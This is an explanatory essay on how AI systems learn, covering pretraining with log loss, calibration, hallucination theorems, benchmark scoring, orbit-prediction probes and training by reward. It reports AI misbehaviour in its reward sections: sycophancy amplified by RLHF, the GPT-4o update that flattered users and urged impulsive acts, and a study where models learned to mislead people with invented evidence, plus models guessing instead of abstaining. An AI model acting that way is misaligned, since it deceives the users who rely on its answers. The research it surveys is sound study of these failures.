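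A loss function measures how bad this prediction was. Language models use log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the word that actually came next:

loss = −ln p(actual next word)

Here the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If the network had given "library" a probability of 0.99, the loss would have been 0.01, and with a probability of 0.01 it would have been 4.6.

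The training algorithm then calculates the gradient, which is how quickly the loss would rise if each adjustable number increased slightly. A tiny network might have just two such numbers, a score of 0 for "library" and a score of 0 for "station". It turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. For each score, the gradient is the predicted probability minus 1 if that word came next, or minus 0 if it didn't. If "library" came next, the gradient is −0.5 for "library" and +0.5 for "station". The algorithm moves each score a small step in the opposite direction. With a step size of 0.1, the score for "library" rises to 0.05 and the score for "station" falls to −0.05. The probability of "library" rises from 0.5 to 0.525, and the loss drops to 0.64. This procedure is called gradient descent.

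In a real language model, the scores come from many layers of calculation with billions of weights, and the algorithm works back through the layers to find the gradient for each weight. Because every text uses the same weights, a step that improves one prediction also shifts others. This lets the network apply a pattern to new sentences, but it also means nobody can correct one fact as neatly as MYCIN's builders could correct one rule.

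Log loss has a useful property. Suppose that 70% of the texts put the garden behind the library and 30% put it behind the station. If the network gives "library" a probability of *q*, its average loss is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

This comes to 0.69 when *q* is 0.5, 0.61 when it is 0.7, and 1.39 when it is 0.99. The lowest point is at 0.7, the true frequency, so a network that exaggerates its confidence does worse. If the score counted only correct first choices, 0.51 and 0.99 would do equally well.

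Pretraining therefore pushes a model towards calibration, where its confidence matches how often it is right. A calibrated weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on many days sees rain on about 70% of them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces results showing that GPT-4, a 2023 model, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after training by reward.

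### How many examples are enough

A network could reach a low loss by memorising its examples, which would be no help with new ones. Computational learning theory studies when success on examples carries over. In its simplest case, a learner chooses from a finite set H of hypotheses, one of which is exactly right, and settles on any hypothesis that fits all *m* training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its choice will then be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases, provided that

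m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

The proof starts with a hypothesis that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases. It fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and all *m* with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). At most |H| hypotheses are that bad, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is less than |H| × e^(−εm). Requiring this bound to be no more than δ and solving for *m* gives the formula.

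Suppose a rule for telling public gardens from private ones consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, so there are 2^20 possible rules, about a million. For an error of at most 5% and a confidence of 99%, the formula gives 20 × (13.86 + 4.61), so 370 examples are enough. Doubling the number of possible rules adds only 14 examples, but halving the permitted error doubles the number needed, to 739.

One assumption behind the guarantee is that the right hypothesis is in the set. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an older kind of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man with "his mind". The previous two words are "out of" in both cases, so it will be wrong at least half the time, however many examples it gets. Modern models can have a milder form of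 this problem. The language model DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. It receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens, which makes the letters hard to count. A related model that spelled the word out letter by letter got the right answer, 1.

The formula also assumes that the training examples are independent of one another and come from the same source as the new cases. If all the gardens in the training photographs were in flower, the 5% limit does not apply to photographs taken in snow. Millière and Buckner describe a sceptical view that language models succeed mostly on tasks that resemble their training examples. The evidence for this view includes cases in which performance drops sharply after a superficial change of wording.

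The formula is only a rough guide for large language models. Writers often copy from other texts, so the texts are not independent. No setting of the weights could predict every next word correctly, because people can continue the same sentence in different ways.

### Learning at second hand

A model trained only on text has not observed the garden and depends on what people wrote about it, just as everyone depends on other people for the date of their own birth. Philosophers call this source of knowledge testimony, and they disagree about what entitles us to rely on it. David Hume thought that we trust other people's reports because experience has shown that they usually match the facts. Thomas Reid thought that we may believe what people tell us unless we have a reason to doubt it.

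Pretraining resembles Reid's position more than Hume's, since the algorithm adjusts the weights towards every text without first checking whether it is true. In one respect it accepts testimony more readily than either position allows, because log loss depends only on what the texts contain. If the garden has moved but 70% of the guidebooks repeat its old location, a perfectly calibrated network will give that location a probability of 0.7. Copies of a text also count separately unless engineers remove them, much as MYCIN's formula would have counted three reporters who relied on the same agency as three separate sources.

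During pretraining, a network can't ask a witness how they know something or go and look, as a person can. But texts contain clues to their own reliability, and a network that predicts well has to use some of them, because different words tend to follow "According to the council's map" and "My cousin reckons". Text can also convey facts that nobody bothers to state. Cyc's staff had to write down that horses have heads, while a network can learn this from many sentences that make sense only if horses have heads. Later training can correct some errors learned from the text, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that it reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

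If the guidebook's author walked to the garden, the model's answer traces back to someone who knew. A reliabilist could accept the answer if information passed on this way is mostly true for places like this one. But some answers don't trace back to anyone who knew, as when engineers deliberately train a model on invented documents.

### Facts that appear only once

Even if every text were true, a learner could not work out some facts unless the texts stated them. Suppose 1,000 people each have one of 365 possible birthdays. One person's birthday gives no clue to another's, so the learner needs a true statement about each person. Those 1,000 statements would be enough, which is far fewer than the sample-size formula gives. With 365^1,000 hypotheses, 5% error and 99% confidence, the formula gives about 118,000 examples.

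In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

The team's explanation links producing answers to judging them. One can use any language model as a judge by counting an answer as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible wrong answers. The test for the judge is a mixture, half of it valid answers and half random wrong ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the work, prove that

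error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid answers, and δ now stands for a kind of miscalibration, the gap between how often the model's own answers pass the threshold and how often true answers do.

Suppose the training data never mention a person's birthday, and the model has to name a date. A model with no reason to favor any date gives each one a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Since 1/365 is below it, the judge rejects every date, including the right one, and so misjudges half of the mixture. No answer passes the threshold, so δ is zero, and the error rate must be at least 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%. A date picked at random is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

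To estimate how often such questions come up, the team used a method that goes back to Alan Turing. It takes the share of items seen exactly once in a sample as an estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20 of 100 butterflies are each the only one of their species in the net, the next catch has roughly a 20% chance of being a new species. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) connected this estimate to hallucinations, and the later papers extended the result to questions and to the answer "I don't know".

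Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthdays appear only once. The singleton rate, *sr*, is then 20%. For *N* statements, the theorem says that with a probability of at least 99%

error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For a calibrated model this gives 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18%. The same theorem shows that some calibrated method would err no more than about 20% of the time, so the limit is close to the lowest achievable error rate. With only 1,000 statements, the third term would be larger than 2 and the theorem would guarantee nothing. The 20 million birthdays that appear only once indicate how many birthdays are missing from the data, and the model has to guess the missing ones. The theorem doesn't imply that the model must get those 20 million wrong.

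Adding "I don't know" to the training data does not eliminate hallucination, because a calibrated model would then give that answer only about as often as it appears in the data. But a system can avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. A database of questions and answers that replies "I don't know" to any question it doesn't contain never hallucinates, just as MYCIN was safe when it replied "unrecognized response".

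The theory fits some errors better than others. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because these appear often in the data. Titles of books and articles are usually repeated too, on web pages and in reference lists, yet models have often invented them. Rarity therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and Kalai and colleagues suspect that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

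Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, extend this result by proving that any model that gives some probability to statements outside its training data will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and that more data alone will not prevent this. Their proof keeps the original theory's assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This assumption is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, where someone who knows the rules can work out an answer they have never seen. Miscalibration alone does not prevent hallucination either. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that a training method designed to protect private records made simple models less calibrated and more prone to hallucinate.

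*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) replaces the assumption and adds a "frontier" of unseen statements that the data make plausible but don't settle. If each has an even chance of being true, a model that draws on them will produce, on average, one discovery for every falsehood.

To test this, they fine-tuned two open models on known materials, varying the share of training examples whose combination of chemical elements appeared only once. They then asked the models to propose formulas for materials that entered the database later. Models trained with a higher share got more formulas exactly right, and a similar experiment on DNA sequences gave the same result. A higher share also led to more wrong formulas when one of the models was tested on unseen materials from the same period as its training data. When the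 team trained that model on the same examples three or five times, its calibration worsened and the benefit of a higher share disappeared. The experiments support a link between rarity, discovery and error, but they don't test the birthday theorem directly, because a model can generalise from a combination of elements it saw once to related materials.

### Why models go on guessing

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests undermine this effort by rewarding guesses. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave only a little. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's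 o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

They propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses L points, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns p − L(1 − p) on average. This is more than zero only when *p* exceeds L/(1 + L), so a penalty of 3 makes guessing worthwhile only above 75% confidence.

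The team tried a simple safeguard on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they differed. In this first round, the questions did not mention how answers would be scored.

| Model | Accuracy without the safeguard | Accuracy with it | Score with a penalty of 1, without the safeguard | Score with a penalty of 1, with it |
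|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The difference between accuracy and the penalised score is the share of wrong answers. For GPT-5, the safeguard cut that share from 44% to 14% but lowered accuracy by seven points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions did state the scoring, versions of the safeguard improved the scores of all four models at every penalty tested. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

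These results show that accuracy scores can make a more cautious system look worse, but not how much of today's hallucination comes from such scores. Nor do they show whether models trained with stated penalties for wrong answers would be more careful in ordinary use, where people seldom say how sure they want an answer to be. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions are unanswerable, but that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain.

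### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Unlike a stranger's birthday, the motion of planets follows laws. Johannes Kepler could predict orbits from their geometry, and Isaac Newton later found laws that explained Kepler's patterns and much else. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's laws.

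Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier ones. The network predicted very accurately, even for systems that were not in its training data. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a method that repeats each planet's last position. A hundred steps ahead, it was about 1,000 times smaller.

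The team developed a test called an inductive bias probe, because good predictions do not show how a network makes them. Anything that learns from a few examples has to extrapolate, and the way it tends to do so (its inductive bias) shows which cases it treats as alike. In Newtonian mechanics, a system's motion depends on its state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The team made 100 small datasets that paired points on orbits with numbers calculated from the state, using a different formula for each dataset. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each one and compared its predictions for other orbits with those of an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state directly.

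The network often made different predictions for orbits in similar Newtonian states, whereas the oracle made similar ones. It also often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states. This suggests that the network did not rely on the Newtonian state.

The team also tested whether the network could predict force. Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is F = G × m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and G is a constant. After fine-tuning on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. The team then fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and summarised its predictions using symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all of them nonsensical. In one, the force was proportional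 to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance, and in another it was proportional to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The same procedure recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions all five times, so the task was possible for a model that had the right state. The formulas describe the network's mistakes, but they need not match anything it calculates internally.

A simpler experiment by the same team suggests how a network can predict well without understanding what it predicts. An object moves left or right along a row of five positions, or stays put. To predict which moves are possible next, a network needs only to distinguish the left end, the right end and the positions between. Networks trained on such sequences always predicted a possible move, but on new tasks they tended to confuse positions that allow the same moves. The team found a similar tendency in networks trained on the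 board game Othello, though other researchers have found that such networks do track the board. Predicting orbits may allow a similar shortcut, since the geometry of an ellipse is enough to continue an orbit.

One objection is that the orbits contain almost no information about the planet's mass, one of the quantities in Newton's law. This mass affects the force on the planet but cancels out when calculating how a light planet moves around a heavy sun, so the network could hardly learn it from the orbits. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two known forces from each test orbit in the training examples, which left only the effect of distance to work out. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, which produced another wrong law, with the force proportional to m₁/e^r.

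The probe's short round of fine-tuning may also fail to bring out everything a network has learned. Millière and Buckner warn that a system may fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. The probe also compares the network only with a theory that the researchers choose, so a network that had found Kepler's ellipses would fail a test for Newton's forces despite having found something real. Still, the changing formulas are evidence against this network having one consistent rule for force.

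The result may also depend on the type of network. Vafa and colleagues point out that another team recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbital data in 2023, after building his laws of motion into the network's design. That network's knowledge came partly from direct programming and partly from learning.

Generalizing from this network to every system that learns by prediction is a still larger step. Millière and Buckner call it a "redescription fallacy" to infer that a language model can only predict tokens from the fact that pretraining rewarded token prediction. Large models learn from far more varied material, including physics textbooks, and go through further training. Uzunoglu and colleagues note that in 2026 such models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. The orbit experiment gives good reason not to treat accurate prediction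 as proof that a system has found the underlying law, but it does not show that learned systems cannot find one.

### Learning within a prompt

A language model can also use new information without any change to its weights. If a visitor pastes in a council notice saying that the garden moved behind the station in May, then asks for directions, the model can answer "behind the station". In a new conversation without the notice, it will name the library again. A model can also pick up patterns this way, so after a few examples of place names next to their map codes, it may produce the right code for the next place. Researchers call this in-context learning.

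Pretraining makes this possible because texts often introduce a name or pattern and rely on it later, so a network that ignored the earlier part would predict badly. Most language models are transformers, networks that use a mechanism called attention. The network updates a list of numbers for each token layer by layer, and attention lets it use information from other tokens when it does. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the network connect "it" with "class". It can connect a question about the garden with the earlier notice in the same way. The weights determine how the model uses the notice, but the new location exists only in the temporary numbers the model calculates from the prompt.

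A fact in a prompt therefore has some of the advantages of direct programming, because people can read it, trace it to the council and delete it. Many systems now search for relevant documents and add them to the prompt automatically, which reduces hallucinations. But Kalai and colleagues point out that on tests that give no credit for abstaining, a model still does better to guess when the search finds nothing useful.

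In-context learning can also miss an underlying law. Vafa and colleagues gave three large models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's position at 450 moments and the force on it at ten of those moments. They told the models that the planet was orbiting the sun, but not that the ten numbers were forces. Someone who suspected gravity could have worked out one constant from a single example and then calculated the other forces from the planet's distance. Most of the models' predictions were poor. The test covered only five simulated solar systems, and newer models may do better.

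## Training by reward: when success, rather than accuracy, shapes what a system holds

Pretraining pushes a language model towards whatever its training texts contain, true or not. Developers then usually train it further by reward, a method called reinforcement learning. Accuracy matters in this training only if it affects the score. Developers can score an answer by whether people like it, by whether it passes an automatic check, or by a formula that also grades how sure the model claimed to be.

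### From a score to a change in probability

Suppose a model answers the question about the garden eight times. Two answers correctly put it behind the library and score 1 each, while the other six are wrong and score 0. A popular training method subtracts the average score, here 0.25, from each score, leaving +0.75 for each correct answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. It then adjusts the model's weights so that answers above the average become more probable and the rest less probable. If all eight answers score the same, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

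Reward can favor a model that always gives its likeliest answer, even where log loss favors one that divides its probability among several. Suppose a model's first choice is right on 70% of questions and its second choice on the other 30%. Log loss is lowest when the model gives the two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If each correct answer earns one point, a model that picks its answers in those proportions averages 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58 points per question, while one that always gives its first choice averages 0.7.

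Chasing reward without limit can spoil other things a model has learned, so developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The best possible result is then

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Here π_ref(y) is the probability the starting model gives to answer *y*, r(y) is the reward for that answer, and β is the strength of the penalty. The symbol ∝ means the results still need rescaling to add up to 1.

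Suppose a visitor wrongly believes that the garden is behind the station. The starting model gives the true answer a probability of 0.6 and a flattering false one, "behind the station, as you say", a probability of 0.4. With β = 0.5, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's probability by e², about 7.4, before rescaling, whether or not the answer is true. If the flattering answer gets the extra point, its 0.4 becomes 2.96, and its final probability is 2.96/(2.96 + 0.6), or 0.83. If the true answer gets it instead, its probability rises to 4.43/(4.43 + 0.4), or 0.92.

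The starting probabilities matter too. If the flattering answer had begun at 0.01, the same extra point would have raised it only to 0.07. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove more generally that, under the formula, a behaviour becomes more common exactly when answers that show it have a higher average reward than answers that don't, where the average gives extra weight to the highest rewards. The change is small wherever the starting model was already nearly certain.

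### Rewarding what people like

People usually compare pairs of answers rather than score every answer themselves, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. In the usual version, a one-point lead means that people prefer the higher-scoring answer 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, of the time. The flattering answer in the example had a one-point lead, which was enough for the model to give it five times out of six, even though it was originally the less likely answer.

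Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief. To test whether reward models encourage it, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistake to factual questions. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The team then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others.

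Human preferences explain some of this, though less than one might expect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to measure how much answers validated the user in three collections of human comparisons. The preferred answer was more often the more validating one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Ties were the most common result in all three collections, and the preference for validation was often strongest where agreeing was appropriate.

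The averages combine groups of judges with very different preferences. On false claims about morals or relationships, the margin in favour of validation was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on answers, but −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries to capture diverse values. Sycophancy also has sources other than reward. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points, without any further training.

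Rewarding approval can quickly change a model in public use. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes weakened its main reward signal.

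Even people who don't want to be flattered can approve a false answer because they fail to notice the error. An earlier paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), found that training a model on human approval made it no better at its tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often. When answering questions, the model learned to defend errors with selected or invented evidence and with arguments containing subtle mistakes about cause and effect.

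### Rewarding correct answers

Automatic checks remove the need for a human judge. A program can compare an answer with the known one, or run code to check whether it passes its tests. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used this kind of reward to train models on factual questions. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and earned a point only if another language model judged the answer correct. The team removed every test question about a fact that also appeared in training.

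The table gives the share of correct answers on Natural Questions, one of the team's four tests. For comparison, they also fine-tuned each model to imitate the correct answers to the same training questions.

| Model | Before training | After imitating correct answers | After training by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30% | 29% | 46% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 23% | 25% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21% | 24% | 34% |

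Training by reward also beat imitation on two other tests, though on one the lead was sometimes small. Neither method helped much on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, where all three models scored around 4% or 5%.

### What reward does to confidence

A reward for correctness alone encourages guessing, as do the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticised. The leading models they tested had been through many kinds of training, so their scores cannot isolate the effect of reward, but experiments on small models can.

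In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) built a game in which they could calculate exactly what a calibrated player would believe. A key normally opens a chest 80% of the time, but in 5% of cases the lock has changed, so the key never works and a hammer does. After two failures with the key, the chance of a changed lock is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2²), or 57%.

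Models trained only to predict games by such a player came very close to this, giving the hammer a probability of 56%. Training by reward raised it to 77%. After a single failure, the chance that the lock has changed is 21%, and training by reward lowered the hammer's probability from 22% to 10%. The hammer is the better choice once the chance that the lock has changed passes about 44%, so both changes improved the models' play. But they also made the models' probabilities misleading as estimates of whether the lock had changed. GPT-4's loss of calibration after training by reward fits this pattern.

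Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, put confidence into the reward itself. Their model gives an answer and then states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. If *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

reward = c − (q − c)²

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states a confidence of 0.6, it earns 0.84 when the answer is right and −0.36 when it is wrong, an average of 0.36. If the model claims certainty, it earns 1 or −1, an average of only 0.2. A model that states an answer's probability of being right, *p*, as its confidence earns p² on average, so it also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right.

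Log loss would not work in place of the squared term. If a model gave an answer with a 60% chance of being right and stated 60% confidence, its average reward would be −0.07. It could get a higher reward, exactly 0, by giving an answer that was sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that came with passages of text, often after removing information needed for the answer from those passages. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten bands by stated confidence and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so a perfect score would be zero.

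| Training after pretraining | Accuracy on similar questions | Calibration error on similar questions | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

For the model trained only for correctness, the error rate and the calibration error were both 37% on the similar questions and both 46% on the other tests, as one would expect from a model that claimed to be certain of nearly everything. Its calibration error on similar questions fell during training because it got more answers right, but its stated confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

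Rewarding confidence barely reduced accuracy and helped even on unfamiliar tests, though the error on those tests, 0.21, is still large. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence a model states while reasoning. Both methods need training questions with known answers, so they cannot directly grade confidence on unsettled questions.

### Does reward add knowledge or bring it out?

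Yang and colleagues' models answered more questions correctly after training, although the training had not covered the facts in the test. Before training, the team asked each model each test question 128 times. When a model's usual answer was wrong but the correct one had appeared 9 to 16 times, training made the correct answer its usual one in about 52% of cases. When the correct answer had never appeared, this happened in only 6–13% of cases. Given 256 attempts, the original models could usually produce the same facts that the trained models gave on the first attempt, so training had mostly made stored facts easier to reach.

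In principle, reward can teach a model a fact by confirming a guess. A model that guessed dates at random for a stranger's birthday would need 365 guesses on average to earn a point. Turing wanted to supplement this slow kind of teaching with language.

Researchers disagree more about skills, since a model might build a new one from parts it already has. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Models rewarded for correct answers did better than their starting models when each had one attempt, but the starting models overtook them on every benchmark when given many. On one set of mathematics problems, a starting model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 percentage points after 128 attempts.

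Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another 2% of the time. In 256 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both at least once. If training raises the first rate to 95% and cuts the second to zero, the average rises from 26% to 47.5%, but the model can no longer solve the second problem.

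Yue and colleagues concluded that reward helps models find solutions they could already reach but doesn't add new ones. But a model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions learned to solve a wider range of problems.

Counting attempts in this way also gives credit for right answers reached by bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if the reasoning is correct too, and finds that by this measure training helps however many attempts are allowed. But lucky guesses cannot explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. They read the starting model's solutions to 25 of the hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics problems, and found sound reasoning for 24 of them. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

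The clearest evidence that reward can build new skills comes from an artificial task in which every step can be checked. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) first trained a network from scratch to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time, such as replacing "ae" with "c". They then gave it a point each time it reduced a string to the correct single letter. Solving the harder problems one rule at a time would have exceeded the length limit. Before the reward training, the network solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, it could solve problems of this kind within 16 attempts, because it had combined rules into valid shortcuts. For example, it turned "bae" directly into "a", skipping the step in which "ae" becomes "c" and leaves "bc", which becomes "a".

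The team found the same effect in Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, when it had to simplify logic circuits under a similar limit. After training by reward, it solved, within 16 attempts, 57 of 160 circuits that were too long for the step-by-step method. Before training, it had rarely solved any of them, even with 1,024 attempts. *KARL* (2026) reports that a model that searches for information came to at least partly solve 37% of the tasks it had previously failed completely.

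These results conflict less than they seem to, because training by reward requires a system to succeed occasionally. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, taught three small models to move the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and to add three to the first digit. All three could do either operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 test problems that combined them. Training by reward then made no difference to two of the models. The third, which had happened to solve 6 of 2,000 practice problems before this training, improved from 0 to 48%. When Qu first gave the models just 100 worked examples of combinations, training by reward improved all three. *Select and Improve* (2026) likewise found that reward extended a model's ability to combine skills only if it had already seen some combinations.

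Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues measured how many successes training needs. They made the switch from key to hammer rare in the pretraining data and counted the groups of attempts in which at least one switch was likely to succeed. With about 35 such groups, a training run had an even chance of learning to switch. When the switch appeared in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it. At the 1-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned it with four or eight times as much training.

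The model could also apply what it learned to cases where it had never succeeded. In one run, it never tried the alternative tool on one of the obstacles, yet the probability that it would do so rose by 93 percentage points because switching had worked on others. The formula for the ideal result doesn't account for this, since it adjusts each answer according to that answer's own reward, while in a real network all the answers depend on the same weights. Reward can therefore produce a skill that the model did not have in any usable form, provided that it learned the parts in pretraining and has some early successes by chance.

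### Learning from experience instead of from people

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI systems should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. They say human text is running out as a source of improvement and cannot contain discoveries nobody has made. A system that imitates human reasoning also inherits its mistakes. One trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events as the work of spirits.

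They think approval has a similar limit, because a person who judges a plan before anyone tries it may reject it without being able to see how good it is. They want "grounded" rewards, which measure an action's results. For example, a grounded reward for a cake recipe would come from someone who has eaten the cake rather than from an expert who has only read the recipe. Their main example from mathematics is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 human proofs, produced 100 million more by practising with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

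The best reply, suggested by AlphaProof's use of human proofs, is that a system learns little from experience if it never succeeds. Qu's two stalled models had every part of the solution and still learned nothing from practice. Programs that learned board games by playing against themselves needed no human examples, but most of their games had a winner, so they had successes to learn from. A system trying to cure a disease isn't guaranteed any success, and using what people have written about medicine may be its only practical way to reach a first one.

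Choosing what to measure is also difficult. Silver and Sutton's list of possible grounded rewards includes likes, sales and profit, yet thumbs-up ratings from real users helped make GPT-4o flatter people. They could answer that a thumbs-up is another judgement made in advance, because people usually rate advice before acting on it. But later measurements can mislead too. A language tutor rewarded for exam results, one of their examples, might teach its pupils to pass the exam without being able to hold a conversation. Silver and Sutton suggest that user feedback could correct a badly chosen measure. That would work if the pupils noticed the problem, but the reward would again depend on human approval.

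## Simulation: practising in a model world, reasoning by running a model, and copying a brain

Training by reward takes many attempts, and failed attempts in the real world take time and can injure people. A delivery robot learning to cross roads by trial and error can make its mistakes safely in a simulated town. Machines also run simulations to answer questions. Some researchers hope to go further and simulate a particular brain, along with whatever its owner knew.

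### Practising in a simulator

Programmers usually build a robot simulator from the laws of mechanics. They supply the shapes and masses of objects and settings such as friction, and the program calculates the result of each action. The robot's network practises in the simulator for reward, and engineers then copy its weights into the real robot, which has to cope with whatever the simulator got wrong. A program that practises chess against itself doesn't have this problem, because it practises under the rules of the real game.

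Suppose a robot has to push a block so that it slides to a mark 0.5 m away. Friction slows the block at a steady rate of μg, where μ measures how strongly the block and the table grip each other, and g is 9.81 m/s², the acceleration due to gravity. A block that starts at speed *v* therefore slides a distance of

d = v²/(2μg)

A block that starts sliding at 1 m/s stops after about 0.10 m if the coefficient of friction, μ, is 0.5, and after 0.17 m if μ is 0.3. In a simulator that sets μ at 0.5, the robot will learn to push the block at about 2.2 m/s, which takes it to the mark. On a real table where μ is 0.3, the same push sends the block 0.83 m. More practice in the same simulator would not help, because the robot already scores perfectly there.

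Roboticists call this kind of mismatch the reality gap. In *Virtually Impossible*, Kugele, Neemeh and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 82 roboticists, many of whom thought the gap was significant. Some thought it was too large for them to usefully test their robots in simulation.

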